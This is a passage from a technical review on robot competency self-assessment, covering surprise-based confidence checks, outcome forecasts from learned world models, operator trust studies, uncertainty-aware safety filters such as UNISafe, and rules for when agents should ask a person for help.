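Ratheesh and colleagues also simulated a spacecraft whose sensor noise differed from what its model assumed. The index fell towards 0 when the true noise variance was twice the assumed value and rose towards 1 when it was half. An alarm that responds only to low values will therefore miss the error of a model that predicts too much spread. The researchers then applied the index to a spacecraft steered by a reinforcement learning policy, in three sets of 100 simulations. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft followed its intended orbit and dropped as the spacecraft drifted away.

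### Deliveries with fixed and changing obstacles

Conlon and colleagues tested ET-GOA on a simulated robot that carries cargo across a 50-by-50 grid to one of three goals. Craters damage the robot, and hitting enough of them makes the delivery fail. Dust zones, which are usually near craters, make its movements erratic. The robot can see both kinds of obstacle up to 10 squares away. It had learned a separate policy for each goal by Q-learning on an empty grid, so the policies never learned to avoid obstacles, and the robot's main protection was its choice of goal.

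At the start, the robot knew where all the obstacles were. They stayed in place in the fixed environment, but in the changing one they moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge. The researchers compared three methods, running each for 100 deliveries in each environment. The first picked a goal at random. The second assessed all three goals once, at the start, and picked the one with the highest confidence. The third, ET-GOA, began the same way but reassessed, and could switch goals, whenever the Surprise Index for the number of craters or dust zones in view fell below 0.05.

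With fixed obstacles, both assessment methods led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no significant difference between the two. With changing obstacles, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. The paper gives the delivery counts only in a plot, but its test statistics imply that the choice of method explained about 23% of the variance in deliveries in each environment.

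A second experiment tested whether the reported confidence followed the difficulty of the task. In 100 runs, the grid started empty, filled with obstacles at step 10 and emptied again at step 30. In another 100 runs, the order was reversed. At the start and after each change, confidence was significantly higher in the group whose grid was empty. Conlon and colleagues did not compare the confidence scores with the proportion of deliveries that succeeded, so the experiment does not show whether the scores were accurate.

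The test with changing obstacles also does not show how much the Surprise Index contributed. The single-assessment robot could not use what it observed after setting off, so any method of reassessing might have beaten it. A robot that reassessed every ten steps would have been a better baseline.

This was an easier test of ET-GOA than one with a learned transition model would have been. The robot's model was a copy of the simulator with the same transition function, and its only errors were in the positions of the obstacles, which the robot could correct by looking around.

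### Forecasts from learned models

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained a recurrent neural network on trajectories of random actions, then used it to simulate complete attempts at a task from the starting state alone. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and, in Pusher, using a robot arm to push a ball to a target. The reported confidence is the share of simulated attempts that succeed, for example "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". Unlike the ET-GOA score, this is a probability, so the researchers could check it against actual outcomes.

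They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Each figure covers 1,000 forecasts.

| Model | Pole on a cart | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model that samples whole trajectories | 0.145 | 0.088 |
| One-step Gaussian model | 0.218 | 0.199 |
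| Recurrent model with a single prediction | 0.312 | 0.162 |

The one-step Gaussian model, the kind PETS combines in its ensemble, mostly gave forecasts near 0% or 100% on Pusher, and these matched the observed frequencies poorly. A model can thus give a reasonable spread for each step but a poor probability for the whole task. This is partly because the Gaussian model has no memory. In one version of Pusher, the arm's strength varied and was hidden from the models. The Gaussian model scored 0.211 there, against 0.060 for the recurrent model, which could use earlier movements as evidence of the arm's strength.

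*Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains the world model to predict the agent's competence at a task directly, along with the dynamics.

### Confidence in an outcome and spread of the next state

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. On the first, dust sends it to one of four neighbouring squares with equal probability at every step, but there are no craters and it has plenty of time. On the second, it has to pass five craters, with a 0.1 probability of hitting each, and one hit ends the delivery. The next state has an entropy of 2 bits on the dusty route and only 0.47 bits beside a crater. But the robot is certain to arrive by the first route and has only a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance by the second.

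Unlike entropy, confidence in an outcome depends only on the user's goal, how much of the spread fails to meet it, and how the risks add up over the task. If the dusty route takes between 70 and 90 seconds, confidence is 100% for a limit of 100 seconds and zero for a limit of 60, though the predicted states are the same.

The same difference appears in a learned model of the Pusher task. *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) used an ensemble of recurrent models to forecast the arm's chance of getting the ball to its target within 30 seconds, and split the entropy of the predicted states into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

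| Condition | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.505 | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the actions | 0.794 | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Unfamiliar states | 0.843 | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The unfamiliar states had the highest total entropy, but the forecast was more pessimistic for noisy actions. Acharya and colleagues infer that the noise caused more variation around the line between success and failure.

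The 84.3% forecast warrants more caution than the 75.2% one because the models that produced it were working outside their training data, as the high epistemic term indicates. The paper doesn't report how often the arm succeeded, so the forecast could be far off. An operator who saw only the forecast would send the robot into unfamiliar states more readily than into noisy ones.

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty more cleanly may improve such forecasts. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, point out that a network trained to predict noise also absorbs some of the model's own errors, which the ensemble then counts again. They train an ensemble, then train another network on the differences between real trajectories and the forecasts of randomly chosen members. On Pusher and a simulated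 drone, the resulting trajectories matched the real distribution more closely than those of two comparison models.

### A separate check on the model

Every forecast of an outcome assumes that the model is right, so the forecast can't also serve as evidence that it is. Factorized machine self-confidence, the framework behind ET-GOA, therefore keeps the two questions apart. Israelsen and colleagues define five indicators:

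- Outcome assessment measures whether the likely results are good enough for the user.
- Model and data validity measures how well the model's predictions match what the robot observes.
- Solver quality measures how good the robot's plan is compared with that of a trusted planning method.
- Alignment with user intent measures whether the robot's goals match what the user asked for.
- Historical performance draws on the robot's record in similar tasks.

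Their paper works out outcome assessment and solver quality in detail and discusses the other three as harder problems. Conlon and colleagues use the Surprise Index to measure model validity in their 2024 follow-up. The robot computes the index for each monitored part of the state and takes the lowest value. The operator's screen shows this value next to the outcome score.

They tested the check on a small wheeled robot, in simulation and in a laboratory. The world model was again a simulator, not a learned model. It predicted the robot's position, which the robot compared with its measured position every second. The table gives the average index over 20 runs per condition.

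| Condition | Simulated robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly separated accurate models from inaccurate ones. But values of 0.88 and 0.91 are too high for a well-calibrated model, whose index would average 0.5 for one coordinate and less for the lowest of three. The simulator must have predicted much more spread than actually occurred, as in the spacecraft test with the better sensor. In the experiments on thresholds, the researchers also kept the predicted variance at 1 or above. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, a coordinate has to be almost 2 metres off before its index falls below 0.05, which is a large error in a test area of 4 by 10 metres.

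A higher threshold made the reported confidence more accurate but triggered more reassessments. Each check took 0.003 seconds, while each reassessment took 46 seconds on average because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a Mars rover might justify a higher threshold than a food delivery robot.

Reassessing helps only if the model has changed since the last forecast. The delivery robot adds newly seen craters to its map, so its second forecast is better than its first. But on the slippery floor in Push-T, rerunning the same predictors would only give the operator the same false forecast that the block will stop. If the index stays low after a reassessment, the robot should warn that its confidence score is unreliable.

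### Studies with human operators

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes the fullest published test of such reports on people. The online experiment recruited 155 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the Frogger study did, but these participants had to make decisions while the robot was moving. Each guided a simulated robot past craters and debris and could switch between driving it and letting it drive itself. Their 5-point bonus shrank with each manual move, dropped by 3 points if they abandoned the task, and went to zero if the robot fell into a crater.

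Before some tasks, the robot displayed a message such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The software based the message on 100 simulated runs for one group and chose it at random for another. Everyone also did tasks without a message. Separately, half of the robots drove well and the others made random moves about half the time.

| Comparison | Result | Reported effect size |
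|---|---|---|
| Failures, informed message against none | Significantly fewer | Cramér's V = 0.22 |
| Failures, good driving against erratic | Significantly fewer | Cramér's V = 0.35 |
| Trust in the robot's capability, informed message against none | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.06) | not reported |
| Trust in its reliability, informed message against none | Slightly higher, not significant (p = 0.25) | not reported |
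| Trust, good driving against erratic | Significantly higher | Cohen's d = 1.13 for capability, 1.0 for reliability |

Cramér's V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The published statistics for informed messages, a chi-square of 19.8 over 904 tasks, give a V of 0.15 rather than the reported 0.22, so the benefit may be smaller than reported. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each participant did several. Failures fell, but people also abandoned more tasks when they saw a message.

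Participants did more of the driving themselves when the message expressed low confidence, and this tended to hold whether or not the message was accurate. An inaccurate confidence score could therefore mislead them as easily as an accurate one could help. The researchers did not test whether informed messages prevented more failures than random ones, which would have separated the value of accurate information from the effect of seeing any warning. As they describe the method, the simulations behind the informed messages used the good driving policy for every robot, so an erratic robot's message could have been too optimistic.

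*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises an earlier and larger study, in which a delivery truck had to avoid a motorcycle gang. The 255 participants each decided 40 times whether to send out the truck, and different groups saw outcome assessment, solver quality, both or neither. Either report strongly improved the total score, had a weaker positive effect on trust, and barely changed decision time. The summary doesn't give effect sizes. Conlon and colleagues also cite an experiment, *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), as evidence that reports before a task improve operators' decisions and performance.

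These studies tested reports made before the task, not reports revised during it. The 2024 paper describes ten demonstrations of ET-GOA on the physical robot, with the paper's first author as the operator. When a box blocked the path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and the operator steered it around the box. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the route alone. The operator knew how the algorithm worked and what the labels meant, and Conlon and colleagues say full studies with other people are still needed.

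## Robot safety filters: calibrating when to override an action

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's main controller proposes and substitutes a fallback if the proposed action could make failure unavoidable. The main controller can be a learned policy or a person with a remote control. The filter intervenes automatically, whereas Conlon and colleagues' delivery robot reports low confidence and leaves the decision to its operator.

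A safety filter needs a threshold for how much uncertainty justifies an override. If the threshold is too low, the robot stalls, and if it is too high, the filter acts too late or not at all. UNISafe, a filter from 2025, bases the threshold on ensemble disagreement, while Cao and Bansal's 2026 filter uses observed prediction error.

### The safety value

A safety filter needs a margin l(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. From this it computes a value:

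V(s) = min{ l(s), max V(s') }

where the maximum runs over the robot's available actions. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it does everything it can to avoid failure. Suppose the corridor robot is 2 metres from the top of a staircase, and its margin is the distance to the edge. If it needs 2.5 metres to brake, the value is −0.5, so the robot is still on the floor but can no longer avoid the fall. If it needs 1.5 metres, the value is 0.5.

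The filter predicts the next state under the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold δ, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it takes the fallback action, the one that leads to the highest value.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability traditionally computes this value from known equations of motion. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead computes it in the latent space of a world model. The resulting filter, which later papers call LatentSafe, can handle failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling an open bag of Skittles. It learns the margin from labelled examples and the value from imagined rollouts.

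Errors in the world model therefore carry over to the value. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. In the model's rollout of the car driving in, the car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this rollout would approve the action.

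### UNISafe

UNISafe is Seo and colleagues' response to this problem. They train a separate ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state, and use the Jensen-Rényi divergence as the uncertainty score. It has the same form as mutual information, but uses Rényi entropy instead of Shannon entropy because the version they chose has an exact formula for combinations of Gaussians. For two members with the same variance σ² and a single predicted number, it reduces to

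u = ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4σ²)))

If the two networks predict means 3 cm apart, the score is 0.59 when both predict noise of 1 cm and 0.04 when both predict noise of 5 cm.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold for this score. Suppose there are 99 scores from past data and one new score. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99 past scores is therefore at most 5%.

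Steps within a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories. For their experiment with the game Jenga, they held out 30 trajectories and, for each one, found the score that 90% of its steps stayed below. The threshold ε is the 28th smallest of these 30 scores. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of having at least 90% of its steps below ε.

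UNISafe treats a score above ε as a failure in its own right, by changing the margin to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive constant. The value computed from this margin is negative wherever the robot can no longer avoid either a known failure or an unfamiliar transition. The filter can thus intervene before the robot reaches the unfamiliar region, and the fallback policy learns to stay out of it. MOReL's HALT state works similarly but trains one policy for one task, whereas a safety filter can protect any controller. If even the fallback action has a score above ε, the robot stops and requests human help.

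### Simulation and Jenga results

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From about 10,000 safe starting states, LatentSafe kept the car safe 98% of the time and UNISafe 97%. But in the 181 hardest starts, where the car pointed at the obstacle, UNISafe avoided failure 82% of the time, compared with 63% for LatentSafe. With 500 random drives in the data, the two filters classified states equally well, so the uncertainty score helps mainly when data about failures are scarce.

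In another version, the data contained no failures. With the calibrated threshold, UNISafe's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 94%. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 71%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 90%.

In a harder simulated task, a Franka robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions.

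| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions. Replacing its divergence score with the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures but far more unfinished attempts. Seo and colleagues call this variance "total uncertainty" and say it makes the filter more cautious because it doesn't separate out noise. Strictly, it is only the between-model term of the variance split, but unlike the divergence, it doesn't scale the disagreement between models by the predicted noise.

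A policy trained with a MOPO-style penalty on disagreement failed in 63% of attempts. Adding UNISafe cut failures to 26%, although 33% of attempts were then unfinished. In this task, a penalty that the policy could trade off against reward gave much weaker protection than a filter that treated high uncertainty as failure.

In the physical test, a Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe. Because the replays included only failed attempts, these figures don't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a successful one. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely while the filter corrected erratic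 movements.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A threshold set before deployment can become wrong if conditions change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting it after every observation. Their method keeps a working miss rate αₜ and sets the threshold so that a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors lie below it. After each step it applies the update

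αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 if it did not (a hit).

Suppose the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and the working rate starts at 0.1. A miss lowers the working rate to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, and a hit raises it to 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.105. With 199 recorded errors, the threshold moves from the 180th smallest error to the 189th after a miss, or to the 179th after a hit. The set of outcomes treated as plausible therefore grows after a miss and shrinks slightly after a hit.

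Nine hits offset one miss, so the working rate is stable only when about one step in ten is a miss. Three misses in a row lower it to −0.035, and the method then sets the threshold to infinity until hits bring the rate back above zero.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α₁ is the starting rate. In the example this is 19/T. After 100 steps, the miss rate can be as high as 29%, and after 1,000 steps it can be at most 11.9%. The proof needs no assumption about the data, so it also holds when conditions change. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the threshold fluctuate more.

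### A filter based on observed error

Cao and Bansal apply this update to the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the next image. The resulting threshold q becomes the radius of an uncertainty set around the next prediction ẑ, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that set:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z within distance min(q, q_max) of ẑ

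Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, and the value falls by 0.2 for each unit of latent distance in the most dangerous direction. The lowest value is 0.3 within a radius of 1 and 0.1 within a radius of 2. Only the second is below the override threshold of 0.15 that Cao and Bansal used in simulation. The filter therefore overrides the same action only when poor recent predictions have enlarged the radius.

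The cap q_max keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. Cao and Bansal set it by calibrating on whole trajectories, as UNISafe does, but they use observed errors instead of disagreement. At the start of a run, when there are few errors to learn from, the filter uses the largest radius the cap allows.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) had already combined a safety filter with adaptive conformal inference in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. Their method, ACoFi, measures how far an action's estimated safety value exceeds a revised estimate made one step later, and raises the switching threshold when these errors grow. They criticise UNISafe for keeping robots out of unfamiliar regions that may be safe.

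### The slippery car and the Franka arm

Cao and Bansal compared all four filters on the simulated car whose speed rises by half in a slippery zone. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives that didn't include the zone. LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe failed because its ensemble score stayed low, just as disagreement stayed low on the slippery floor in Push-T.

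ACoFi's error score was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The score compares two safety estimates, both learned in the same wrong world model, so they can match while the car is in danger. Cao and Bansal's filter responded to the jump in observed error and steered the car away in time. This test follows one drive in detail and gives no failure rates.

In the second simulation, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. They then doubled or halved the model's time step, or delayed its images by two or four steps. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar, which often left the arm stalled.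 High disagreement caused too many overrides in this task, whereas low disagreement caused too few on the slippery floor.

The hardware test used a Franka arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed throws and 20 successful ones with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
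|---|---|
| Like the training data | A significant number with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with Cao and Bansal's filter and with UNISafe, few with the other two |
| Images delayed by 10 steps | Half as many with the best rival as with Cao and Bansal's filter |

UNISafe did well on the forceful throw because the action was unfamiliar. But the ensemble's score stayed below the threshold for the delayed images, which were about two thirds of a second old, because they looked normal.

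None of these conditions changed only the scene's appearance. A change in appearance, such as different lighting, can also raise latent error, and the filter might then override safe actions. Seo and colleagues did test changes in appearance in Jenga, where UNISafe kept working when the target block changed colour and stopped the robot when the image differed greatly from the training data.

Searching for the lowest value takes extra computation. Cao and Bansal's filter needed 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but the robot had 67 milliseconds available.

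### What the guarantees cover

Each of these methods has a statistical guarantee, but none guarantees that the robot will avoid failure. The table also includes *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), which sets the threshold from actions known to be hazardous.

| Method | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|
| UNISafe | False alarms on trajectories like those in the calibration data |
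| ACoFi | Long-run share of steps on which the safety estimate was too optimistic by more than the allowed error |
| Cao and Bansal | Share of steps on which the latent error exceeds the radius |
| Mootz and colleagues | Chance of accepting a hazardous action in one step |

UNISafe's calibration data contain no examples labelled as unfamiliar, so its guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions it misses. For example, a score that was always zero would produce no false alarms but would miss every unfamiliar transition.

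For Cao and Bansal's filter, the long-run result of Gibbs and Candès applies to the uncapped threshold. Their own theorem covers the capped radius that the filter actually uses. With the hardware settings, it states that at least 75% of trajectories will have a miss rate no higher than

0.20 + 0.25 + 17/T

where 0.20 is the target miss rate, 0.25 is the share of steps that the calibration of the cap allows to exceed it, and T is the number of steps. Over 150 steps, or 10 seconds, this comes to 56%. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration data. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption, and a newly slippery floor would too.

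Even a guaranteed long-run miss rate of 10% would not determine when the misses happen, and one could happen just as the car reaches the obstacle. A miss may also be harmless, because the latent error may concern something irrelevant to safety. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" for similar reasons, and Cao and Bansal state that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

The approach of Mootz and colleagues sets the filter's threshold using the scores of known hazardous actions. If 99 of these are available for calibration, and the filter refuses every action that scores at least as high as the fifth lowest, a new hazard gets through with a probability of at most 5%, provided it resembles the old ones. To conclude that the robot also stays in a recoverable state, we need a fallback that works. The 5% limit applies to a single step, so if a controller proposed 20 hazardous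 actions and the misses were independent, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

Such a filter can also refuse too many safe actions to be useful. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions, then count the safe actions that share a group with a hazard. If 30% of safe actions do, any filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share to stop every recorded hazard. In their simulated navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe actions and hazards. At the same guaranteed level of safety, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals of the three designs they compared.

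### Before and after the action

A safety filter can measure disagreement among an ensemble's models before the robot acts, so it can prevent a first mistake, such as an unfamiliar pull on a Jenga block. But disagreement fails to reveal errors that all the models share. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* found that, in a driving simulator, ensemble disagreement was barely better than chance at distinguishing situations with an obstacle from those without one.

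Observed error can reveal such shared mistakes, but only after they occur. At 15 images a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels about 7 centimetres before the next image arrives, and it then needs room to brake. The car had that room because it entered the slippery zone some distance from the obstacle. If the zone had begun at the obstacle's edge, the first large error would have come with the collision.

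*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) accounts for randomness in the environment, which UNISafe does not. An egg sliding off a spatula may land upright or flip over, depending on how oily the spatula is, and a filter that considers only the typical outcome can approve a risky action. Their method searches for the worst plausible next state under the world model's predicted distribution, using conformal prediction to determine which states count as plausible. On a Franka arm, this cut the filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. However, the search is centred on what the model has learned, so it may miss effects that were absent from the training data.

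Cao and Bansal compared disagreement with observed error but did not combine them. A combined filter could use disagreement to refuse unfamiliar actions and observed error to become more cautious when familiar actions go wrong. It would still need a fix for the stalling that UNISafe showed in the vase task, since a second reason to override can only make overrides more frequent.

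## Agents that ask a person for help

When even the fallback action is unfamiliar, UNISafe stops the robot and asks a person for help. A request takes the person's time, and the answer can be late or wrong, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask.

### The cost of a question

Suppose an agent fails with probability p if it acts alone and with probability q if it follows a helper's advice. A failure causes damage D, and each question costs c in the same units. The agent should ask when

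pD > c + qD

which is the same as p > q + c/D. If the damage is 100, a question costs 4 and the helper fails 1% of the time, asking has an expected cost of 4 + 1 = 5. The agent should therefore ask when its own probability of failure exceeds 5%. The table shows how this threshold moves when one number changes.

| Situation | Ask when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| As above | 5% |
| Damage of 10 instead of 100 | 41% |
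| Question costs 20 because the person is busy | 21% |
| Helper fails 10% of the time | 14% |
| Helper replies in time only half the time | 9% |

In the last row, the agent incurs a penalty for every question but acts alone if no answer arrives. The threshold is then q + c/(rD), where r is the chance of a timely reply.

An answer is more useful if the agent learns from it. If one answer also lets the agent match the helper in nine similar situations later, the cost per decision drops to 0.4 and the threshold to 1.4%. If the agent can ask only a fixed number of questions, it should ask them in the situations where the expected saving, (p − q)D, is largest. This is hard because the agent doesn't know which situations lie ahead.

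### Why dispersion is a poor trigger

The rule depends on the chance of failure, the damage it would do and how much a helper can improve the outcome, none of which dispersion measures. On the dusty route, where the delivery robot was certain to arrive, a trigger set at 1 bit of entropy would interrupt someone at every step for no benefit. On the slippery floor in Push-T, a disagreement trigger would make the agent ask for help less often as its predictions got worse.

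Even harmful randomness doesn't always justify a question. If gusts of wind will knock the robot over half the time whatever anyone advises, p and q are both 50%, and the agent loses 4 by asking and gains nothing. Epistemic uncertainty is a better guide to when to ask, because a person may know what the agent has not learned. But it also doesn't account for how much damage a failure would do, and it misses errors that all the models share.

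*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) compares an uncertainty score with a human supervisor and shows both kinds of mistake. The score gave no warning of a safety violation at one step and triggered a request for help at another, where the agent was behaving correctly. The paper's method, AIM, instead learns a value function that indicates where a person would intervene, and uses its estimates to trigger requests. AIM soon stopped asking for help in places where the agent had become competent, while the uncertainty score kept triggering requests there.

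### Action advising

Research on action advising studies how a learning agent should spend a limited supply of advice. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based requests on uncertainty about values. Their agent's network ends in several output heads, five in the main experiments, each of which estimates the long-term value of every action. The score is

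μ(s) = average over actions of the variance across heads

If the five heads value an action at −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.18. If the other actions have similar variances, the score exceeds the threshold of 0.11 and the agent asks for help. Each head estimates an average return, so randomness alone doesn't make their estimates differ once they have learned that average.

One test was a grid with a goal and several holes. Next to a hole, the agent had a 25% chance of falling in, whatever action it took. It could receive at most 700 steps of advice, and each request brought advice until the end of the episode. Da Silva and colleagues compared their method with advice at random times and with importance advising, in which the helper steps in when its own value estimates for the best and worst actions differ greatly. Both alternatives used all 700 steps. The uncertainty-based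 agent stopped asking early, with some advice left unused, and performed as well as importance advising.

In the video game Pong, it did better than both while using less advice. That result is less certain, because it comes from 20 runs and the published graph shows only 60% confidence intervals.

The cost rule requires estimates of both how much the choice of action matters and how much the agent has left to learn. Importance advising measures only the first, and disagreement between heads measures only the second. The helpers were also programs (an optimal policy in the grid and a trained agent in Pong), so their replies were always immediate and unaffected by fatigue.

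*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds the option of reusing earlier advice. The agent trains a model of its teacher on that advice and can consult the model instead of asking again. The framework uses epistemic uncertainty to choose between asking, reusing advice and acting alone, but it can use other measures too.

### A guarantee for irreversible mistakes

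These agents could start a new episode after falling into a hole. But an agent that can't undo its mistakes can't safely estimate its probability of failure by trial and error. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a choice between two actions, where one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no algorithm can guarantee the right choice. They therefore give the agent a mentor. Whenever the agent asks, the mentor shows the action they would take in the current state.

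Because exact states rarely recur, the agent also has to transfer advice between similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization. For transitions, it states that

‖P(·|s, πᵐ(s)) − P(·|s, πᵐ(s'))‖ ≤ L ‖s − s'‖

Here πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and L is a constant. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of next states. In words, advice from a nearby state s' has almost the same effect in s as the mentor's own choice in s would. The paper's example is an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks.

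At each step, a default learner predicts what the mentor would do and proposes that action. Among the states where the agent asked for help because they were unfamiliar, it finds the nearest one where the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. Suppose ε is half a metre, and the corridor robot's mentor has advised "forward" at 2 metres and "back" at 6 metres. At 2.3 metres, the robot can carry out a proposal to go forward, but it must ask if the proposal is to go back, because the nearest "back" advice is 3.7 metres away. The agent also asks at random steps to improve the default learner.

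The agent decides when to ask for help by its distance from earlier advice, not by its uncertainty about transitions, values or actions. This test serves the same purpose as answering "I don't know" in KWIK. The agent never learns a transition model or observes a reward.

The theorem bounds regret, which is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's. Both start from the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. An agent that chooses the bad action at the first step therefore has a regret of T − 1. Some earlier definitions would count it as successful from then on, because its later actions make no difference.

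With n numbers in the state description, regret and the expected number of questions both grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. The exponent is less than 1, so regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero.

The exponent comes from multiplying the number of errors the agent makes by the risk each one adds. The number of wrong proposals grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). The agent carries out a wrong proposal only if the mentor chose the same action within distance ε, so each one adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so the total added chance shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The agent can lose up to T steps of reward in a catastrophe, so multiplying by T gives the bound.

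The guarantee weakens quickly as the state description gets longer. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the bound scales, not how many questions an agent would actually ask.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a question, over 1 million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 11, as for Hopper | 56% | 10²⁴ |

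The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes. The proof assumes that every answer arrives before the agent has to act. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a lot of computation, exact distances between states and a full view of the state. In Frogger, for example, two moments with the same four features would be at distance zero even if the cars were faster in one of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

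### A robot that learns when help is useful

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with real operators. The robot explores difficult terrain and sometimes gets stuck or covers the same ground repeatedly. A remote operator can then place a waypoint for it to follow. At each step, a network estimates the long-term value of carrying on and of asking for help, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate instead of using an uncertainty score to decide when to ask.

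The network's input includes the robot's recent speed and progress, the time since the last alert and a local map of obstacles. It learned from 134 simulated episodes in which software imitated novice and expert operators. During training, it also had to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after help. These two quantities are close to the two sides of the cost rule.

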